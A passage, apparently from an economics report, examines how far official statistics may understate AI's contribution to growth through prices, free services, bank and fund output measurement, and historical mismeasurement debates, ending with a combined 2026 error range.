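If AI makes services cheaper to produce, competition should push their prices down, and a price index could record part of the gain. Highfill and Samuels looked for this in their April paper, using the same classification of AI-intensive industries and the same comparison as in their February study of productivity. They found that output prices in AI-intensive industries grew about 2.3 points a year more slowly than elsewhere in 2022 and 2023, after allowing for earlier differences. The averages in their paper give the same result:

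| Average growth in output prices, % a year | Before 2022 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 1.20 | 2.28 | +1.08 |
| Other industries | 2.22 | 5.58 | +3.36 |
| Difference | | | −2.28 |

AI-intensive industries raised their prices faster than before. The estimate is negative because other industries raised theirs much more, during unusually high inflation. Energy, food and supply problems affected factories and restaurants more than software companies, so AI may have had nothing to do with the difference, and Highfill and Samuels do not attribute it to AI.

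The result also adds less to their February finding than it seems to. In their accounts, growth in an industry's output price equals the contribution of its input prices minus its TFP growth. Input prices explain only about 0.2 of the 2.3 points. The other 2.1 points reflect the TFP difference they had already reported.

Classifying industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022 left the price difference almost unchanged, at 2.4 points, but TFP now accounted for only 0.9 points of it and smaller increases in labour costs for the other 1.5. Slower price growth is therefore a more robust finding than TFP's contribution to it, but it could reflect weaker wage growth as much as better production.

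If AI did hold prices down, official indexes recorded at least some of the effect, which is evidence against the idea that the productivity gains are hidden. The indexes could still have missed improvements in quality, which would mean true prices grew even more slowly than the indexes show. To study AI's effect directly, Highfill and Samuels want price indexes that hold the quality of AI constant and data on each industry's spending on AI.

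### Free services

A free chatbot is an extreme case of a missing price. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, estimated how much faster measured economic growth would have been if the national accounts included free services. They treat these services as barter, in which households exchange their attention or personal data for a service. They value each service at what it costs to produce, and they count a free chatbot as marketing for the paid version.

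Business use of free services is an intermediate input, so counting it leaves GDP unchanged, but counting household use adds to GDP. Including free services would have raised annual growth in 2022–2025 by 0.22 percentage points for GDP and 0.18 percentage points for private business TFP.

These estimates cover far more than AI. They include newspapers and magazines, radio and television, podcasts, web search, video games and company websites, to the extent that advertising or marketing pays for them. The total was $1,489 billion in 2025, including what businesses used. AI services and AI-made content make up one of four categories. Korinek and McKelvey's measure also includes free AI use, because it counts computing whether or not the user pays.

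For a forecaster, the change from earlier years matters more than the full 0.22 points. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* gives the figures for 1995–2022 as 0.09 points for GDP and 0.08 for productivity. The annual growth missing from the accounts has therefore risen by 0.13 points for GDP and 0.10 for productivity. Nakamura and colleagues think AI is the likely reason for the break in 2022. If their prices are right, a reasonable estimate is that the accounts miss about a tenth of a point of growth a year because of free AI.

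The prices are the weakest part of the calculation. Between 2015 and 2025, free content added only 0.03 percentage points a year to nominal GDP growth but 0.15 points to real growth, so most of the effect comes from the assumption that content became cheaper. For AI content, Nakamura and colleagues use a price index that fell by 41% a year relative to prices in general. Half of the index follows cloud computing prices, and the other half is based on a finding that the datasets used to train AI double in size every eight months. But doubling the training data does not make a model twice as useful. Nakamura and colleagues also have little data on how people divide their AI use between work and home. They call the estimates preliminary and expect the price of AI content to stabilise soon.

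### Consumer surplus and GDP-B

Valuing a chatbot at its cost leaves out most of what it is worth to its users. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they do pay. Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists have proposed a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which would track this surplus alongside GDP.

To estimate the surplus from AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each survey respondent a single random amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. The share of people who accepted at each amount shows how the value of AI varies among users. In March 2026, the average value was $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 12 months and an estimated 115 million users, this gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

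Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion for July 2026. Average value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase since then came from new users. Collis estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of revenue from AI tools in the United States, so users seem to have received most of the benefit.

These totals depend heavily on a small group of users. About 12% of people in the March survey would not give up AI even for $500. Counting each of them at $500 adds $60 to the average, nearly half of the $124.50. The median user would have given up AI for about $11.50. Some of the users who refused $500 may value AI at far more than that, which would make the estimate too low. But the question was hypothetical, and people might accept less if the offer were real.

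The surplus grew by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2% of GDP. Adding 0.2 points to GDP growth to account for this would be a mistake, because GDP also excludes the surplus from other goods and services, such as antibiotics, bread and web search, and some AI users may now get less from older services because they use them less. Nearly half of the people in the March survey also used AI for work. Part of what they value is being able to do their jobs faster, and if that leads to more output or higher pay, the accounts may already include it.

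The cost-based approach to free services estimates missing production, which a forecaster can reasonably add to measured output when checking progress towards a growth threshold. The surveys are good evidence that people benefit from AI, but they measure missing welfare, which does not count towards that threshold.

### When AI replaces a purchased service

AI can also reduce GDP by replacing something people used to buy. Suppose a million households each write a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $600. Spending on legal services falls by $600 million, and at first GDP falls by the same amount, about 0.002%. The households have done the work themselves with AI's help, and national accounts leave out most services that households produce for their own use. Nakamura and colleagues likewise leave amateur online content out of their adjusted GDP, though they value it at $407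 billion in 2025.

If a business makes the same switch, GDP does not fall. The law firm's output falls by $600, but statisticians also subtract $600 less in purchases from the client's output, so the client's value added rises by as much as the law firm's falls. Output-saving change lowers GDP directly only when a final buyer makes the switch.

Coyle and Poquiz expect the fall in recorded output to be a short-run effect that may reverse as the economy adjusts. The households still have $600 million to spend, and the lawyers can take on other work. If the households spend the money on something that the lawyers, or others who would have been idle, now produce, GDP returns to its earlier level. The households then have their wills and $600 million of other things, but the accounts show no growth. Output per hour is less affected at first, because the lawyers' billings and hours both fall.

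To work out how much of the missing $600 million is production, statisticians would need to compare the two kinds of will. If they are the same product, a good price index would record that the price of a will had fallen from $600 to almost nothing, and real output would not drop. If the chatbot's version is more likely to contain mistakes, and nobody is liable for them, it is a worse product, and part of the fall in real output is genuine.

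Replacing purchased services with free AI has little effect on GDP growth unless it becomes very common. To lower growth by even 0.1 points in a year, households would have to replace about $30 billion of purchased services that year, or more if they spent some of the savings on something else. That $30 billion is about twice the worldwide consumer revenue from AI tools in 2025.

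## Adjusting for banking and finance

Depositors pay for a current account by accepting a low interest rate, even when the account seems free. Borrowers pay for the bank's work through a higher interest rate than the bank pays for its funds. Statisticians never see either payment separately from the rest of the interest, so they have to estimate it. Finance was among the industries that used AI most in the Census Bureau's 2018 data, so it is a natural place to look for AI productivity gains that the statistics miss.

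### Why statisticians have to impute bank output

National accounts normally treat interest as income passed from borrowers to lenders, not as payment for a service. *Measuring the Services of Commercial Banks* (Hood, 2013) explains that if statisticians treated all bank interest this way, banks would seem to subtract from national income, because their fees don't cover their running costs. Statisticians therefore count part of the interest as payment for a service.

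The accounts call this output FISIM, short for financial intermediation services indirectly measured. The 2025 System of National Accounts renames it "implicit financial services on loans and deposits". Commenting on a draft, the UK Statistics Authority (2025) pointed out that the payment is an imputation, which no customer is legally obliged to make. The formula is

FISIM = loans × (loan rate − reference rate) + deposits × (reference rate − deposit rate)

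The reference rate is an interest rate free of any service charge. The British statistics office, ONS (2017), describes it as the pure cost of borrowing, with the reward for risk removed as far as possible. If the reference rate is 3%, a depositor who accepts 1% gives up 2% a year in exchange for payments, record-keeping and safekeeping. A borrower charged 7% pays the bank 4% a year to assess the application and manage the loan.

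For a bank with 100 of loans at 7% and 100 of deposits at 1%, the result depends on what statisticians subtract:

| Method | Services to borrowers | Services to depositors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% reference rate for both | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5% reference rate for both | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5% for loans, to match their risk, and 3% for deposits | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3% for both, after subtracting expected loan losses of 1% | 3 | 2 | 5 |

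With a single reference rate and equal loans and deposits, the choice of rate affects GDP but not the total value of banks' implicit services. GDP changes because households hold a large share of deposits and their banking services are final consumption, while services to business borrowers are intermediate inputs. The accounts also treat the services that come with a mortgage as an input to the production of housing. In Hood's revised figures for 2008, about 42% of the implicit services of American commercial banks went to final users.

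### How risk can count as output

If the reference rate is 3% and a bank replaces safe loans at 5% with risky ones at 7%, its measured services to borrowers double, from 2 to 4 per 100 lent, even if it does no extra screening. The extra interest covers expected defaults and compensates the bank's owners for the risk of larger losses, but customers get no additional service. Later losses, even heavy ones, don't reduce measured output, because the accounts leave out gains and losses on a bank's assets.

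After the 2008 financial crisis, the US national accounts overstated growth in banks' services to borrowers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimated that the nominal value of these services grew by about 45% between 2007 and 2011, even though lending had barely grown and many banks had failed. Borrowers were defaulting at unusually high rates, and BEA was counting the interest that covered those losses as payment for services. When BEA later subtracted expected losses, its estimate of growth over the same four years fell to about 1%.

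Basu, Inklaar and Wang argue in *The Value of Risk* (2008) that statisticians should also remove the reward for risk. They see a bank's main service to borrowers as screening and monitoring, and its price as the difference between the loan rate and the yield on an equally risky market security that comes with no service. This method gives the table's 5% reference rate for loans and its total of 4. The remaining 2 is income for the savers who ultimately bear the risk.

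They support this with a point about consistency. When a factory borrows 100 from a bank at 7%, the official method subtracts 4 from its value added as purchased bank services. If the factory sells bonds at 5% instead, the method subtracts nothing. Its value added therefore rises by 4, when it should rise by only the 2 it saves on screening. The factory's measured output thus depends on who bears the risk of lending to it.

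To estimate the size of the error, Basu and colleagues used American banks' quarterly regulatory filings from 1997 to 2007. They compared mortgages with mortgage-backed securities, consumer loans with securities backed by such loans, and business loans with commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. They found that the official accounts overstated imputed output from lending by 45% on average, total bank output by 21%, and GDP by 0.3%. The effect on GDP was small partly because much of the lending was to businesses, whose measured value added rises when measured bank output falls.

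The official figures also implied, implausibly, that banks were more capital-intensive than oil refineries and earned a return on buildings and equipment 8 percentage points above the private-sector average. Removing the reward for risk brought both measures close to normal.

The matching was rough. For most loan types, the calculation compared the average rate on all outstanding loans, some of them years old, with current market yields. The market securities also tended to default less than bank loans, so the true overstatement may have been larger than 21%.

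*Improving productivity measurement in the UK financial services sector* (Correa-Jimenez, Davies and colleagues) reports that the sector's TFP rose by about 40% between 1990 and 2007, before the financial crisis, and then fell by 24% by 2014. From 1997 to 2007, the sector's output grew rapidly while employment hardly changed. Academics and bankers interviewed for the study thought that high-risk, high-return products had inflated the pre-crisis figures. Some of the later fall was probably real, since stricter rules required more compliance staff and ended some profitable lines of business.

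### The defence of official practice, and what has changed

Official manuals treat bearing risk as part of what a bank sells. A small firm that can't issue bonds can borrow only because a bank accepts the risk of a loss, and the firm pays the bank for doing so. Kornfeld (2021), in *Alternative Price and Volume Measures for Commercial Bank and Fund Management Services*, cites Fixler and Zieschang as defenders of this view. The view doesn't resolve the factory example, because bondholders also accept risk and nobody counts that as a service.

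The practical defence is stronger, because a risk-matched rate requires a market security comparable to each kind of loan, and the prices of such securities can be erratic. BEA included mortgage-backed securities in its reference rate until 2005, when it dropped them because perceptions of risk had begun to affect their yields. In a panic, those yields could jump above the rates on existing mortgages, and a risk-matched method would then record banks as providing negative services.

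BEA has revised its method several times. Before 2003 it treated all of a bank's net interest as payment for services to depositors. *Measuring the Services of Commercial Banks in the NIPAs* (Fixler, Reinsdorf and Smith, 2003) explains the change that recognised services to borrowers.

In 2013 BEA limited the calculation mostly to loans and deposits, smoothed the split between borrowers and depositors, and began subtracting expected loan losses. Each quarter, its estimate of these losses moves 7.5% of the way towards the rate at which banks are writing off loans. In the last quarter of 2008, banks wrote off loans at an annual rate of 1.81%, but the estimate rose only from about 0.7% to 0.8%.

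For 2008 as a whole, the 2013 revision reduced the measured implicit services of commercial banks from $287 billion to $231 billion (19%), and measured GDP by about $24 billion. BEA deliberately kept the reward for risk, which Hood distinguishes from expected losses. Basu and colleagues' objection therefore still applies, though their 21% figure describes the older accounts.

The 2025 international rules leave the dispute open. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Consolidated List of Recommendations*, countries should use a single reference rate for loans and deposits of all lengths, so the reward for lending long-term stays in bank output. The experts could not agree on whether to exclude the reward for bearing default risk and left the question for later research. The IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026) sets 2029–30 as the target for countries to adopt the new rules, so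 they should have little effect on the figures for 2026.

The dispute also matters less for growth than for the size of the sector, since overstating GDP by a constant percentage doesn't affect growth. A change in the reward for risk mainly changes the recorded price of bank services, because statisticians estimate the quantity separately. Interest margins still determine banking's weight in total output, but the resulting error in growth is small. If 0.3% of GDP is misclassified as bank services, and those services grow five percentage points faster than the rest of the economy, the error in GDP growth is 0.015 percentage points.

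### Measuring the quantity of bank services

Measuring productivity requires measuring output, and there is no agreed unit of banking output. American statisticians mainly count what banks do. BLS counts cheques and electronic transfers for ordinary current accounts, the number of savings accounts, and the number of loans of each type. It combines these counts into an index, weighted by the revenue each brings in, with no adjustment for quality. BEA bases its estimates on this index.

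Australia, Canada and many European countries use deflated balances instead. They take the money value of loans and deposits, remove general inflation, and treat the result as the quantity of service. If a bank's deposits grow by 10% while prices rise by 3% and customers make 2% more payments, a count of payments gives growth of 2%, and deflated balances give 6.8%.

Both methods have weaknesses. Deflated balances make a bank seem to produce more when house prices rise faster than other prices, even if it arranges the same number of mortgages for the same kinds of buyers. Counts give a $100 deposit the same weight as a $10,000 one, though the larger deposit probably needs more safekeeping. Neither method, as agencies apply it, fully accounts for improvements such as banking apps.

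Kornfeld calculated the output of American commercial banks both ways, including fees:

| Period | Growth using counts, billion 2012 dollars | Growth using deflated balances, billion 2012 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1997 | 68.1 | 32.3 |
| 1997–2008 | 123.7 | 119.3 |
| 2008–2018 | 29.0 | 84.8 |
| 1987–2018 | 220.8 | 236.4 |

Over 31 years the two methods nearly agree, but over a single decade one can show more than twice as much growth as the other. The number of accounts and payments grew faster than deposit balances in the first decade, but balances grew much faster after 2008.

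The choice matters even more over a few months. American bank deposits rose from $13.4 trillion in February 2020 to $15.6 trillion in August, as the government sent out pandemic support and some households cut their spending. A measure based on deflated balances would have counted most of that 16% increase as extra bank output.

AI could mislead the two methods in opposite directions. Suppose an AI assistant moved customers' idle cash into a money market fund every night and moved it back when bills were due. This would add many electronic transfers and reduce average bank deposits. Measured banking output would then rise if it were based on transaction counts and fall if it were based on deflated balances, although customers had gained a single useful service.

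### Fund managers and stock prices

The choice of method has a larger effect on investment funds, because their fees are usually a percentage of the assets they manage. For example, a fund might hold $100 billion of shares and charge 0.5% a year. If share prices then rise by 20%, no customers join or leave, and competition pushes the fee down to 0.45%, the fund's income rises from $500 million to $540 million. Meanwhile, consumer prices rise by 3%, the fund industry's costs rise by 4%, and the fund employs the same people to do the same work.

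| Method | Recorded growth in real output |
|---|---|
| Divide fees by an index of wages and other costs, as BEA does for households' mutual funds | 3.8% |
| Hold the fund's customers fixed and treat the change in fees as a price change, as BLS does in its producer price index | 0% |
| Use deflated balances, as Canada and several European countries do | 16.5% |
| Divide fees by consumer prices, as Australia does | 4.9% |
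| Follow staff numbers, as Britain does for asset managers | 0% |

When fund managers' output is measured by deflated balances, a boom in AI companies' shares can raise the managers' measured productivity, whether or not they use AI. Assets in American mutual funds and similar funds rose by $13.5 trillion between 2003 and 2018, but investors added only $4.6 trillion of that. Most of the rest presumably came from higher asset prices.

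The methods can give very different results. In the United States, the real value of these funds' services to households fell by $1.4 billion from 2008 to 2018 when measured with BEA's cost index. It would have risen by $54.5 billion with deflated balances and fallen by $42.0 billion with the producer price index. Kornfeld suspects that the producer price index overstates price growth because it follows a fixed sample of funds for seven years while investors move their money to cheaper ones.

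If BEA had used deflated balances for banks, funds, pensions and other portfolio management, consumer spending on these services would have grown by up to $170 billion more over the decade. Measured consumer price inflation would have been up to about 0.15 percentage points a year lower. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so published GDP growth would have been roughly 0.1 percentage points a year higher. Kornfeld does not conclude that either method is right, but measured differences in financial productivity between America and Europe partly reflect different statistical methods.

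### Three uses of AI under each method

In Britain, statisticians use staff numbers and pay to estimate the output of asset managers and other auxiliary firms that support banks and insurers. This method values output by its inputs, so unlike counts and deflated balances, it hides labour savings.

The table applies all three approaches to the same AI tools. The figures for the loan department and the asset manager's research team cover only those teams. For the asset manager, the table counts client accounts.

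| What AI does | Counts | Deflated balances | Staff numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank processes the same loans with half the staff | Output unchanged, output per hour +100% | Output unchanged, output per hour +100% | Output −50%, output per hour unchanged |
| A bank stops more fraud for the same price and with the same staff | No change | No change | No change |
| An asset manager cuts its analysts by 20% and serves the same clients | Output unchanged, output per hour +25% | Output unchanged, output per hour +25% | Output −20%, output per hour unchanged |

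American banking statistics should therefore pick up simple labour savings. If an AI tool halves the time staff spend on a loan application, BLS still counts the loan but records fewer hours. The same is true of chatbots that answer customers' questions, as long as customers keep making the same payments and the bank cuts staff or gives them other work that BLS counts.

No method captures better fraud detection, because customers still have the same accounts and make the same payments. It may even show up as inflation. If a lender's AI reduces expected losses from 1% of loans to 0.8%, and the loan rate stays at 7%, services to borrowers in the earlier example rise from 3 to 3.2. The number of loans has not changed, so BEA would record the increase as a higher price for the same service. This would take several years to show up fully, because BEA adjusts its estimate of losses slowly.

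The asset manager's savings can also lower recorded US output if competition forces it to pass them on. Suppose it cuts its fees by 10%. Hourly wages make up about 70% of BEA's cost index for household mutual funds, and they haven't changed, so recorded output falls by 10% even though the fund does the same job. American households' spending on these services is roughly 0.5% of GDP, so a 10% fee cut across the whole industry would make recorded GDP growth about 0.05 percentage points too low.

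This error is older than generative AI. Fund expenses fell by more than a third as a share of assets between 2008 and 2018, largely because investors moved to index funds and other cheap products. AI would increase the error only if it made fees fall faster than they already were.

In Britain, auxiliary firms produce about 15% of the financial sector's output, and the sector produced 8.6% of the country's value added in 2024, so about 1.3% of recorded value added depends on staff numbers. If these firms did the same work with 10% fewer people, total recorded output would be about 0.13% too low, or somewhat less if part of the error cancelled in the accounts of their business customers.

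Correa-Jimenez and colleagues recommend using asset management fees instead. That would stop a cut in staff from looking like a cut in output, but it would need a price index that counted lower fees as lower prices. Britain made a similar change in June 2022, when it began estimating the output of insurers and pension providers from premiums and service charges rather than employment.

British labour data add a separate problem. The Labour Force Survey, which supplies much of the employment data, was not designed to cover each industry properly, and its response rate has fallen from about 40% to 13%. If the survey counts too few bank employees, their output per hour looks too high. A miscount of analysts matters less when statisticians also use the number of analysts to estimate output, because the error then affects both output and hours.

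### Evidence on AI in banks

Few studies measure AI's effect on output per hour in banks. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) examines profits instead, using data on 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mention generative AI, then compares adopters with a combination of other banks weighted to resemble them before ChatGPT appeared.

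After adoption, return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) fell by 4.28 percentage points relative to the comparison group. It fell by 5.17 points among smaller banks and 1.29 points among larger ones. Kikuchi interprets this as the early part of a J-curve, with banks paying for equipment, specialists and integration.

The estimate seems too large for that explanation. Return on total assets fell by 0.46 percentage points, or $46 million a year for a bank with $10 billion of assets. Banks typically earn only around 1% on their assets, so early spending on generative AI would have had to take up well over a third of their profits. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and several American banks failed. If the banks that wrote about AI were more exposed to those shocks, the resulting damage would look like an effect of AI in the comparison. A mention in a filing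 is also a poor guide to how much a bank uses the technology.

Even if AI reduced profits by that much, output per hour may not have fallen. Spending on AI services moves value added from a bank to its suppliers, but the bank's staff may still process more loans per hour. The study is therefore weak evidence that banks' gains are delayed and hardly any about whether statisticians are missing them.

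Older research on automation in lending is a better guide to what to look for. Kikuchi cites a 2019 study by Fuster and colleagues, which found that technology-based mortgage lenders processed applications about 20% faster than traditional ones, without more defaults. Borrowers benefit from a quicker decision, but productivity measured by counting loans rises only if staff also spend less time on each one.

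Banks may also be slow to use AI well. Correa-Jimenez and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which financial firms named old computer systems and the lack of a coordinated strategy as the main barriers to new technology. The survey predates ChatGPT, but a bank's core systems take years to replace, and generative AI does not remove the need to replace them.

The industry data show no sign of a large early gain. When Highfill and Samuels replaced education with finance and insurance in their group of AI-intensive industries, their estimated TFP effect fell by more than half, so finance evidently did not stand out in 2022 and 2023. Those years are too early to rule out later gains, but American bank statistics would have recorded any large, simple savings in labour.

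### How much growth finance could hide

Finance is large enough to matter, but only a huge unmeasured improvement in it could hide much economic growth. Economics Observatory says the United States is the only advanced economy where finance has a share comparable to Britain's 8.6% of GDP. If the American share is similar, and final users buy about 42% of financial services, as they did with implicit bank services in 2008, then financial services sold to final users are worth about 3.6% of GDP. Errors in measuring services sold to other domestic businesses mostly cancel out in GDP.

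If AI made those final services 2% better in a year and the statistics missed all of it, published GDP growth would be about 0.07 points too low. The services would have to improve by more than a quarter in one year to hide a full point of growth. The earlier allowance of up to 0.2 points for unmeasured improvements in services already covers most of this potential error, so a forecaster should not add it again.

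The additional error specific to finance comes mainly from AI making fund fees fall faster. For the United States in 2026, an allowance of zero to 0.05 points a year seems generous. Switching between counts and deflated balances could change growth by about 0.1 points in either direction, but that isn't necessarily related to AI.

Deflating balances could also change the trend that forecasters compare the latest figures with. It would have raised measured growth for most of 2007 to 2019, perhaps lifting the old productivity trend from 1.5% a year to about 1.6%. The recent acceleration would then look slightly smaller, unless deflating balances also raised growth in 2026.

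## Adding up the adjustments: how much growth could be hidden

The adjustments for intangibles, cost-based output, prices and finance each come to a few tenths of a percentage point or less. Forecasters are looking for a change in growth, so whether these errors together could hide an AI boom depends on how much they have grown since AI arrived.

### Constant and changing errors

Suppose true productivity growth was 2.0% a year before AI and the accounts missed 0.5 points of it. AI then raises true growth to 2.5%.

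| Growth, % a year | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True growth | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Published growth, if the gap stays at 0.5 points | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Published growth, if the gap rises from 0.5 to 1.0 points | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

With a constant gap, published growth is too low in both periods but the whole acceleration is visible. With a gap that doubles, the acceleration disappears. In general,

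change in published growth = change in true growth − change in the measurement gap

Someone who shows that the accounts miss half a point of growth therefore also has to show that they used to miss less. When the Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked about gains that output data might have missed, Acemoglu replied that productivity had always been mismeasured and that he saw no compelling evidence of the problem getting worse.

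Economists have had this argument twice before, over computers in the 1980s and over the internet after 2004.

### The computer paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to agree on how much computers had contributed to growth, according to Highfill and Samuels. They attribute the agreement to more years of data, better statistics, new research and a real acceleration in the production and use of computers.

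The statistics did improve. In 1996 BEA began updating the weights in its output measures more often, which mattered because buyers were shifting quickly towards computers. In 1999 it started counting software as investment. BLS made more use of quality adjustment for computer prices and began measuring the services that computers provide as capital.

But BEA also added software to its figures for earlier years, from 1960 onward. Today's figures for the years of the paradox therefore include software, and they still show slow growth. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected the revised figures for remaining errors. They used faster price declines for computers, communications equipment, specialised electronics and software, and added intangibles that the accounts leave out.

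| Growth in US business output per hour, % a year | 1978–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.50 | 3.26 | 1.44 |
| Correction | +0.30 | +0.49 | +0.18 |
| Corrected | 1.80 | 3.75 | 1.62 |

The accounts left out some growth before 1995 but more afterwards, so the correction raises the revival of the late 1990s from 1.76 points to 1.95. If computers had produced large hidden gains in the 1980s, the corrected figures for those years should be much higher than the published ones.

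Most of the gains seem to have come later, after firms had bought more computers and learned to use them. Information technology's share of business investment rose from 24% in 1978–1995 to 31% in 1995–2004. Factories, wholesalers and retailers reorganised their supply chains to cut stocks, waste and staff. By the early 2000s, economists agreed that producing and investing in information technology accounted for more than a quarter of American growth over the period. They found little evidence of further gains spilling over to the firms that used it.

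Better statistics still played some part, because a forecaster in 1990 used accounts that left out software. But the episode is a better precedent for delayed gains than for hidden ones.

### The slowdown after 2004

Published productivity growth fell by 1.8 percentage points after 2004, just as smartphones, online video and social networks were spreading. Some economists suspected that the national accounts were missing the benefits of these technologies. Byrne and colleagues' corrections increase the slowdown to 2.1 points, because they add more growth before 2004 than after it.

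This happened even though some price indexes had become less accurate. For computers, the error in official prices grew from about 8 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 to about 12 in the following decade. But American production of computers and communications equipment shrank from 2.9% of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5% by 2014. Multiplying the error by the share of value added gives a rough effect on growth of 0.23 points in the earlier period and 0.06 points at the end of the later one.

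Software had become a larger part of investment and was harder to price, so Byrne and colleagues tried the extreme assumption that its prices had fallen five percentage points a year faster than measured, but only after 2004. This added about 0.1 points to growth in output per hour. Allowances for better internet connections, online shopping, oil and gas fracking and foreign trade narrowed the slowdown by roughly 0.2 points, but the adjusted slowdown was still slightly larger than the published one.

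They also found that growth slowed sharply in wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing and other industries whose output is relatively easy to measure. If bad measurement had caused the slowdown, these industries should have escaped it.

Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, began by asking how much output the accounts would have to be missing. Had productivity kept growing at its earlier pace, American GDP in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. That is $9,300 for every person in the country, according to the full article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives (2017). Syverson then tested whether hidden gains could be that large:

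- **Other countries.** Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries. The slowdown was no larger in countries where more households had broadband or where digital industries produced more of the economy's output.
- **Value to users.** The highest estimate of what Americans had gained from the internet since 2004 was $863 billion a year, less than a third of the missing output. It valued time spent online at close to the average wage. Estimates based on what people would pay for broadband ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion.
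- **Growth in digital industries.** To account for the missing $3 trillion, their real value added would have had to rise by 440% between 2004 and 2015. The recorded rise was 70%.
- **Income.** National income was running ahead of measured output, as it might if companies were paying people to make products they gave away. But that gap had opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and the extra income went to profits instead of wages.

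The income test is weaker than the others as evidence about AI. It could detect output that firms paid people to produce and nobody bought, but not a faulty price index, which leaves nominal spending and income unchanged. The tests of user value and industry growth show that mismeasurement could explain a small part of the slowdown, but not all of it. The comparison between countries is harder to explain away, since a digital measurement problem should be worse in more digital economies.

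### Growth missed when new products replace old ones

A measurement error can be large and last for decades without hiding a change in growth. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens to price indexes when one company's product drives another's off the market. Statisticians can no longer collect a price for the old product, so they usually assume its price changed in line with those of surviving products. But the new product probably won its customers by being better or cheaper, so this assumption overstates inflation.

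In their example, prices rise by 4% for 80% of products. The makers of another 10% improve them, which lowers their quality-adjusted prices by 6%. Rivals replace the last 10% with better products, which also lowers quality-adjusted prices by 6%. True inflation is 2%, but statisticians who leave out the replaced products calculate 2.9%. If total spending grows by 4%, they report real growth of 1.1% instead of 2%.

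Aghion and colleagues estimated the error for the United States by tracking employment at every private nonfarm workplace. If surviving workplaces keep losing their share of employment to new ones, the new ones are presumably offering something better. By this method, the accounts understated growth by 0.54 percentage points a year between 1983 and 2013.

| Points a year | 1983–1995 | 1996–2005 | 2006–2013 |
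|---|---|---|---|
| Published TFP growth | 1.80 | 2.68 | 0.98 |
| Growth missed | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

After 2005, published growth fell by 1.70 points and missing growth rose by 0.17, so the rise in missing growth explains about a tenth of the slowdown. The estimate of missing growth depends on the assumption about how readily customers switch between products. Other plausible assumptions give an average of 0.43 to 0.72 points, with much the same pattern over time.

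The method also assumes that firms open new workplaces when they introduce new products. This assumption fits restaurants and shops, which account for most of the missing growth, better than it fits software companies.

The half point predates AI, so it does not hide AI's effects. It could start to hide them if AI start-ups began to displace established firms more quickly. Professional services, finance and information together contributed only 0.10 of the 0.54 points, so if AI doubled the error in all three, the measurement gap would widen by a tenth of a point.

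### Counting each gain once

Simply adding up the adjustments for AI would count some gains twice. The most obvious case is AI that one business sells to another. Errors in its price cancel out in GDP, so the total should include only improvements in what the buyer sells. Byrne and colleagues applied this reasoning to computer chips, counting errors in chip prices only to the extent that chips were imported or exported. For the same reason, the total should exclude the 4 points of extra growth in 2025 that Korinek and McKelvey gave as an upper bound.

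Setting both allowances at their maximum can also count the same saved time twice. An accountant who saves two hours a week with AI might spend them building a tool for the firm, which is uncounted investment. Or the accountant might check clients' accounts more carefully, which is an unmeasured improvement in a service. The same hours can't go to both.

An asset and the things people later make with it are separate outputs, as with any machine, so growth in output per hour can include both. That total would be too high an adjustment for TFP growth, because when investment goes unmeasured, so does some of the capital used in production, as in the J-curve. Byrne and colleagues point out that leaving out investment makes published TFP growth too high once the capital stock has caught up.

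The total must also exclude spending on data centres, chips and software that BEA already records. Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimate, according to Axios, that AI investment added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the early 2025 figure used earlier to separate data-centre spending from gains in using AI. The higher estimate suggests that less of the recent pickup in productivity came from using AI, unless the hours spent on construction offset most of the difference.

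### A combined range for 2026

The table gives the extra error that AI may have introduced, in percentage points of annual growth in business output per hour. A plus sign means published growth is too low. Nobody has published these ranges as a set. The allowance for free AI follows Nakamura and colleagues' estimate, and the rest are rough calculations that combine published data with guesses about how much AI helps.

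| Source of error | Low | High | Welfare outside GDP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, testing and reorganisation for AI | +0.1 | +0.3 | | Survey of AI use, with a guess at working time |
| Software and research valued at cost | +0.1 | +0.3 | | Official output shares, with a guess at the gains |
| Better services, including banking | 0 | +0.2 | | Assumed improvement in a fifth of final purchases |
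| Falling fund fees | 0 | +0.05 | | BEA's deflator, with an assumed fee cut |
| AI sold to final buyers | 0 | +0.1 | | Sales data, with assumed price falls |
| Free AI for households | 0 | +0.1 | | Published estimate with a weak price index |
| Wasted AI investment | −0.1 | 0 | | Assumed share of spending on training models |
| Saved hours counted twice | 0 | −0.2 | | Overlap between new assets and better services |
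| Value to users above what they pay | | | +0.2 | Surveys of AI users, as a share of GDP |
| **Total** | **+0.1** | **+0.85** | **+0.2** | |

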